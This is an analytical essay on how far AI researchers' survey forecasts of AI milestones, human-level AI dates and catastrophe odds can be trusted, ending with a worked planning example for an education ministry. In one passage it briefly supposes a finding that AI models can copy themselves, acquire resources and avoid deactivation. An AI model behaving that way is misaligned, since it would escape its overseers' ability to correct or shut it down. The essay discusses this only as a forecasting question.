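| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

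The benchmark forecasts were impressive, but they looked only a year ahead, and some forecasters had newer information than others. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, two-thirds of the forecasters answered after that announcement. The forecasters did worse on effects outside the laboratory, predicting about half the revenue that the companies achieved and three times the actual level of public concern. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data to extrapolate from on those questions. If so, the questions put to AI researchers about whole occupations are also the kind that is harder to forecast.

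The most recent comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In spring 2026, its panelists forecast the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR would measure by the end of the year. The time horizon is the length of the programming tasks, in hours of human work, that the best AI completes 80% of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. This already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and was less than half an hour below the other two groups' forecasts.

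The same panelists also gave a date for eight-hour tasks, which doesn't fit well with their near-term forecast. The median expert expected the horizon to go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours within about eight months, which means doubling every seven months. But the median date for eight hours was 2030, so the next doubling or so would take at least three years. Some experts may have expected a slowdown, but it seems more likely that they extrapolated a trend for the near question and chose a reasonable-sounding year for the far one, as Alexander suspects the conference authors did. The superforecasters' date of 2028 fits their near-term forecast better.

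LEAP experts also missed the advance in mathematics. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. If that chance is spread evenly over the years, it implies roughly a 7% chance by November 2026, almost the same as the conference authors' 8%. The 339 panelists were selected from industry, universities and policy and answered questions every month, but this gave them no visible advantage here. That suggests the evidence available in 2023 and 2025 didn't point clearly to such an early proof.

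### From near milestones to distant dates

HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the slowest one. The researchers' errors on nearer milestones, such as mathematics coming 24 years early, are therefore a poor basis for correcting their HLMI forecasts. They were too pessimistic about text, code and mathematics and, at least in 2016, too optimistic about games and robotics. Forecasting the average milestone well doesn't help much with the date of the last one. The Riemann proof does show that solving famous open problems, which the 2023 respondents put slightly later than HLMI, was not among the last tasks.

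The distant forecasts have hardly been tested. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025, and 2025 ended without it. That outcome was 90% likely if the forecast was right and certain if the true chance was zero, so it barely helps us tell which was correct. The earliest 10% date for full automation of labor (FAOL) is not until 2036.

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast 2025 about equally well, so accuracy over that one year gives no reason to prefer either group's HLMI dates. This weakens an inference that the AI Futures Project makes while calling it naive. It reasons that AI seems on track for HLMI in 2030 because the forecasters were about right on benchmarks and their median date for HLMI was 2030.

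Epoch AI points out that someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still expect HLMI to take decades, because they think benchmarks leave out most of what makes work hard. Near milestones test only the belief about benchmarks. A longer run of results on real jobs would be more informative, and the researchers' forecasts for truck drivers and retail salespeople will eventually provide one.

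### Catastrophe probabilities

The researchers' estimates of catastrophe have no track record, and waiting won't produce much of one. No one could check the forecasts after an extinction, and safe years provide little evidence. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 100 years at 5%, another puts it at 0.1%, and both spread the risk evenly. The first gives a 99.5% chance that the next ten years pass safely, and the second gives 99.99%. Ten safe years would favor the second researcher by odds of only 1.005 to 1.

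Forecasters could instead earn trust on questions that resolve sooner. In the tournament, the domain experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters both to the AI progress that occurred and to extinction. This is weak evidence that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction, because it rests on four related AI questions. Across all the resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, and the most accurate quarter of participants did not hold a distinctive view of that risk.

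In Karger's project, people on both sides of the AI risk debate looked for better questions by naming events that might happen by 2030 and saying how each would change their minds. Karger says in the interview Rodriguez and Harris published that learning the answer to the best single question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap between the groups.

Both sides would change their estimates of the risk if an independent body such as METR concluded that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The sceptics would raise theirs from 0.1% to 1%, which would still be far below the other group's. But they gave such a finding only about a 1% chance of happening by 2030.

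## How much weight the opinions deserve

Even if the researchers' opinions rest on little evidence, how much weight they deserve depends on what people use them for. A government that cites a 5% chance of catastrophe to justify banning a technology needs the estimate to be much more reliable than someone who cites it to show that some researchers are worried. Most of the published dispute is about how governments use these opinions.

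### The case against using the numbers in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore the researchers' catastrophe estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Anyone would ask for their evidence, and they think people should also ask for the evidence behind an estimate of extinction from AI.

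An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI to support such an estimate. Scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones because they understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

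Track records can't easily settle whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster, who always gives the true probability, with a cautious one, who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast separate sets of events, showing reliably that the perfect forecaster is better would take about a hundred million events under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. Far fewer are needed if both forecast the same events. Roughly a hundred thousand would then be enough, or roughly a thousand if every event had a true chance below 1%. About five of those thousand would happen, whereas the cautious forecaster's answers imply ten. But nobody has even a thousand resolved questions about rare AI disasters.

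Their other argument is about legitimacy. They say that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that researchers' guess of 5% is a weak one, even if it happens to be right.

This is a strong case against basing restrictions on the 5% alone, but a weaker one against the survey's dates. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because these can be checked often enough to show who is good at making them. But they complain that forecasters tend to choose milestones that are easy to judge but matter little, such as exam scores. HLMI would matter a great deal, but it happens only once, so nobody can build a track record of forecasting it.

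The critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, partly because some of them told respondents to assume HLMI. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered but regretted it, because the team never specified how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the team hadn't invited authors from the main conferences on AI ethics.

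The assumption about HLMI can't explain the 5%, because the three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment don't include that assumption and their medians were at least as high. Dietterich has a better objection, which is that few respondents can have done a careful risk analysis and nobody asked them to defend their answers.

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their argument in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan has since written, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that their general outlook holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example if AI starts to automate AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan plan regular tests for that possibility, though in their first results expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had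 written. None of this gives a stated probability of extinction a better foundation, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to have changed their minds about that.

### Discounting the researchers and worrying anyway

Other people put little weight on the surveys but still expect powerful AI fairly soon. One is Karnofsky (2021), then co-head of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. In *AI Timelines*, he saw signs that the researchers weren't "thinking too hard about the matter", and likened relying on them to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. He compared several other ways of estimating when AI will transform the world.

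| Basis of the estimate | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Cost of training a model as large as a human brain | Over 10% | About 50% (by 2055) | About 80% |
| Only the years, people and computing spent on AI so far | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own view | Over 10% | About 50% | About 67% |

Someone who shares Karnofsky's view could remove the survey from this table without changing much. But they would then depend heavily on the comparison with the brain, since the estimate that assumes least gives only a 13% chance by 2060. Narayanan and Kapoor call the assumptions behind such brain comparisons tenuous. Critics can at least see and dispute those assumptions, which they can't do with a number typed into a survey.

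He also argues against waiting for experts to agree. No established field studies when transformative AI will arrive, and building one could take decades. If greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently and climate science didn't exist yet, it would be a mistake to do nothing until the field had developed.

Benjamin Todd takes a similar position in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. He is sceptical of the researchers' specific numbers, partly because of the gap between their forecasts for tasks and for occupations, and prefers to reason from trends in AI itself. His review, which includes figures from February 2026, also reports that the median Metaculus date for artificial general intelligence had moved two years later over the previous year, to 2033, after a run of ever-earlier forecasts.

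Todd still compares the survey to 30% of experts saying that your airplane will explode and 70% saying it won't. He argues that their disagreement wouldn't make it safe to board. That is right about airplanes, partly because engineers know a lot about them and you lose little by staying on the ground. If the 30% were passengers with a bad feeling, most people would fly. The analogy shows that disagreement isn't reassuring, but not that the worried researchers know enough to justify an expensive response.

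### Guesses already in use

One of Grace's two defenses of the survey in the AI Impacts FAQ is that it refutes the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. That claim is about what researchers think, so the survey refutes it even if their opinions are poorly grounded.

In the 2023 survey, more than a thousand respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The team had written to about 20,000 published authors, so even if everyone who didn't reply thought the risk was zero, about one in twenty would still have given 10% or more. The median is less certain than this minimum. On the same question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%, but if fewer than about 49% of those who didn't reply would have done so, the median for everyone contacted would be below 5%.

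By 2026 it was clear without a survey that some researchers were worried. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The survey is still useful because it shows that the worry isn't confined to a few famous people.

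Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reaches a different conclusion, based on a survey of over 4,000 researchers. A team at University College London asked them "What worries you most about AI?" and concluded that existential threats were not their main worry. But a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud or surveillance. The team also valued the answers as a record of how researchers see the risks, not as predictions.

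Grace also argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because either rushing or regulating a technology is a bet on how large its benefits and harms will be. She thinks the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whichever official has to decide. This is a modest defense, since an official could also commission an analysis, and Grace herself says that an urgent, more dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers.

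### Whether doubt works in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice relies on a guess of this kind. They say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know this if extinction forecasts are so unreliable.

The comment is a version of the symmetry argument. If weak evidence undermines a confident prediction of disaster, it should also undermine a confident prediction of safety. Bayes' rule makes the point more exact:

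new odds of disaster = old odds × (chance of these survey answers if the risk is high) / (chance of these survey answers if the risk is low).

If researchers would have written 5% whether the risk was high or low, the likelihood ratio is 1 and their answer shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the risk. Whether someone thought the risk was 20% or 0.1% before seeing the survey, they should still think so afterward. The same applies if researchers would have written 0% either way.

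The symmetry argument is sound, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to move toward a middle view. It removes one reason for confidence, and people may have others. Someone could be confident that AI is safe because of how current systems work, and the survey's flaws wouldn't weaken that view. Ignoring the researchers' opinions also doesn't make the chance of early HLMI negligible. The most cautious estimate in Karnofsky's table gave 8% by 2036 without using opinions about AI's progress, though it did use opinions about which other technologies AI resembles.

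According to another comment on the essay, the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity may be tiny because people would try to deflect it, so a low estimate doesn't mean that nobody needs to prepare. A researcher who gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance may likewise be counting on a great deal of safety work. The survey team didn't ask respondents how much any policy would change their answers, which is what a government most needs to know.

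Narayanan and Kapoor answer the symmetry argument in a footnote. They think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, so they look hard for reasons why estimates might be too high and set aside reasons why they might be too low. If someone used low estimates to call for restrictions, Narayanan and Kapoor would do the opposite. This is a principle about when governments may act, and a person can accept it while thinking the risk is 10%.

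Placing the burden of justification only on governments that intervene is also open to dispute, because a government that allows a dangerous technology exposes people who never agreed to the danger, and they could ask for a justification too. The burden should also depend on the measure. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe a scale in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. A measure needs a stronger justification if it anticipates harm that hasn't happened, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. They place voluntary testing of models before release fairly low on this scale, and think it could give defenders time to prepare.

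*AI as Normal Technology* favors policies that help whatever the level of risk, such as protecting whistleblowers and funding research. Few people on either side object to these. But adopting only policies that are worthwhile when the risk is negligible rules out expensive precautions even if the risk is high, so in practice it treats the risk as low. The opposite rule, adopting only policies that are safe when the risk is high, would rule out releasing powerful models openly. The paper recommends cautiously promoting open releases but acknowledges that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so the recommendation is a gamble, though perhaps a reasonable one.

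The burden of proof can also shift as evidence comes in. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls that human-level AI before 2050 used to be a bold claim, and that one writer in 2016 wrote 8,500 words arguing that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was greater than 10%.

### What agreement between wordings adds

A result is firmer if it appears under every wording of a question. In 2023 the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 5% in all four versions of the question. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, it was also at least 5% whether respondents had studied in the United States, Europe or Asia, and whether they worked in universities or industry.

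The four questions are too similar for their answers to count as independent evidence. The philosopher William Wimsatt argued in 1981 that a result is robust when people reach it by methods that would fail for different reasons, and warned that methods can look independent when they aren't. All four questions asked the same population for a percentage and mentioned human extinction. The medians would all be near 5% if researchers really meant 5%, but also if many wrote "5%" just to mean "unlikely", so we can't tell from the agreement which explanation is right.

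It rules out explanations that apply to only one wording, such as Dietterich's point about assuming HLMI. To support the number itself, the team would need to ask a different kind of question, such as one in the "1 in X" format, which greatly lowered the college graduates' estimates.

The finding "at least 5%" is good evidence that researchers don't dismiss the possibility when asked for a percentage, but it is a poor basis for multiplying 5% by the value of everything humanity would lose. The survey can't rule out that the right number is 0.5%, in which case that calculation would justify ten times too much spending.

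A comparison between two of a respondent's estimates can be more reliable than either estimate alone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey of national security professionals, who estimated the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe and how much risk they would tolerate to keep pursuing global leadership in AI. Most put the risk at or above the level they would tolerate. If people exaggerate small probabilities, they may have exaggerated both answers, and the comparison could still be right. It would be worth asking AI researchers the same two questions.

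The surveys support only broad claims about dates. In the 2023 averages, the chance of automation reaches 10% by 2037 whether the question is about tasks or occupations. That is enough to support preparations that would take ten years, but not to time a policy for 2047. *Radical Optionality* makes roughly the same case for preparation, partly on the premise that governments need years to build the capacity to oversee AI capable of such automation and so can't wait until it exists.

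### Better ways to ask and report

The easiest improvement is to report the range of forecasts across question wordings. Adamczewski objects that readers will remember only one number. This is a fair point about headlines, but a planner can use both ends of the range.

A range can also be the opinion itself, which philosophers call an imprecise probability, and it can still guide a decision. Suppose a precaution costs c and would avoid a loss of L if the event happened. With a single probability p, it is worth taking when

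p > c / L.

If the whole range of probabilities lies above c/L, the precaution is worthwhile on any reading of the evidence. If the whole range lies below c/L, it isn't. If c/L falls inside the range, the evidence doesn't settle the choice, and the planner has to look for more evidence, choose something cheaper or follow a separate rule, such as guarding against the worst case. Someone also has to choose the ends of the range, and a very wide range will rarely settle whether to take the precaution.

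Engineers and regulators also have more careful ways of asking experts. In risk analyst Roger Cooke's method, experts first answer test questions with checkable answers. For each, they give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true answer. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should miss about twice. Someone who misses ten times, with the errors split evenly between too high and too low, gets a calibration score of about 0.0001 out of 1 and has almost no influence on the result. The method also gives more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow, so they can't do well just by giving very wide ones.

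For AI, the difficulty is choosing the test questions. The forecast dates for many of the survey's narrow milestones have now passed, and those milestones would make good questions. But people who forecast next year's benchmarks well haven't so far had distinctive views about HLMI, so a high score may be little evidence that their long-range forecasts are accurate. Training has the same limitation. In the geopolitical forecasting tournaments that Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran, about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly a tenth on questions that mostly resolved within a year.

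Discussion may help more. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts research a question, make a first estimate, discuss their differences, and then revise their estimates in private. Each gives a range as well as a best guess. A group that discussed HLMI this way would probably learn quickly whether its members agreed that being a surgeon counts as a "task".

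Granger Morgan, who spent decades interviewing experts for environmental policy, described the limits of such interviews in 2014. He recommended asking for the highest and lowest plausible values before the best guess, and asking experts to explain how the truth could fall outside that range. He advised against averaging experts who disagree about how the world works, because the average may not match any expert's theory. He also warned that people can know a subject deeply without being able to predict it, in which case no interview technique will help. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) had a similar worry about AI, and also complained about the cost and the shortage of suitable experts.

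A careful procedure doesn't remove the effects of wording either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk, assuming current trends continue. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. They surely overlap, so the combined chance could be far lower, and listing risks separately also tends to raise people's estimates. The survey counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, so these figures aren't comparable with estimates of the chance of extinction.

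Asking researchers for their reasons is the improvement that best answers the critics. If a researcher writes "2116, because robots will struggle with unfamiliar homes", a reader can check how well robots handle unfamiliar homes. Reasons also help a government explain its decision to the people it affects. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the persuasion tournament for publishing its forecasters' reasons. They found mostly speculation, which is also useful to know.

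### From two dates to a plan

Suppose an education ministry is planning in 2026 for 2047, when children born this year will be looking for work. One official has read that AI will do everything by 2047, and another has read that this will happen by 2116.

The first step is to turn the dates into probabilities for the years that matter. The numbers marked "about" come from drawing a straight line between known points on the 2023 curves.

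| By | Machines could do every task | Machines could do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2037 | About 30% | 10% |
| 2047 | 50% | About 17% |
| 2116 | Just over 80% | 50% |

The ministry could then write:

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave, on average, a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047, but only about a 17% chance that machines would be able to do so in every occupation by then. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the wording. Both figures are about what machines could do, and employers may take longer to start using the machines.

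Next, the ministry compares this range with its options. A contingency plan that costs 1 million euros and would save 100 million is worthwhile if the chance is above 1%, so the ministry should write one. Closing the medical schools would make sense only if the chance were very high, say 90%, so it should keep them open. Moving a third of the vocational budget into general education might be worthwhile above 30%. Whether the forecast is above 30% depends on which question the researchers were asked, so the survey can't settle this choice. The ministry might try the change in a few regions first.

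The 17% is a mean, and the median respondent gave only 2% for every occupation by 2043. The contingency plan passes with either figure. The mean is the right choice if the ministry thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, and the median is safer if it suspects the extreme answers were careless.

Both columns could also be wrong in the same direction. The contingency plan would still be worthwhile unless the 17% were 17 times too high. The decision to keep the medical schools open is less secure because the 50% could be much too low. AI solved a famous mathematical problem 24 years earlier than the same researchers had forecast. The ministry should decide now what would make it reconsider, such as machines doing most of a surgeon's work in ordinary hospitals, instead of waiting for the next survey's forecast.
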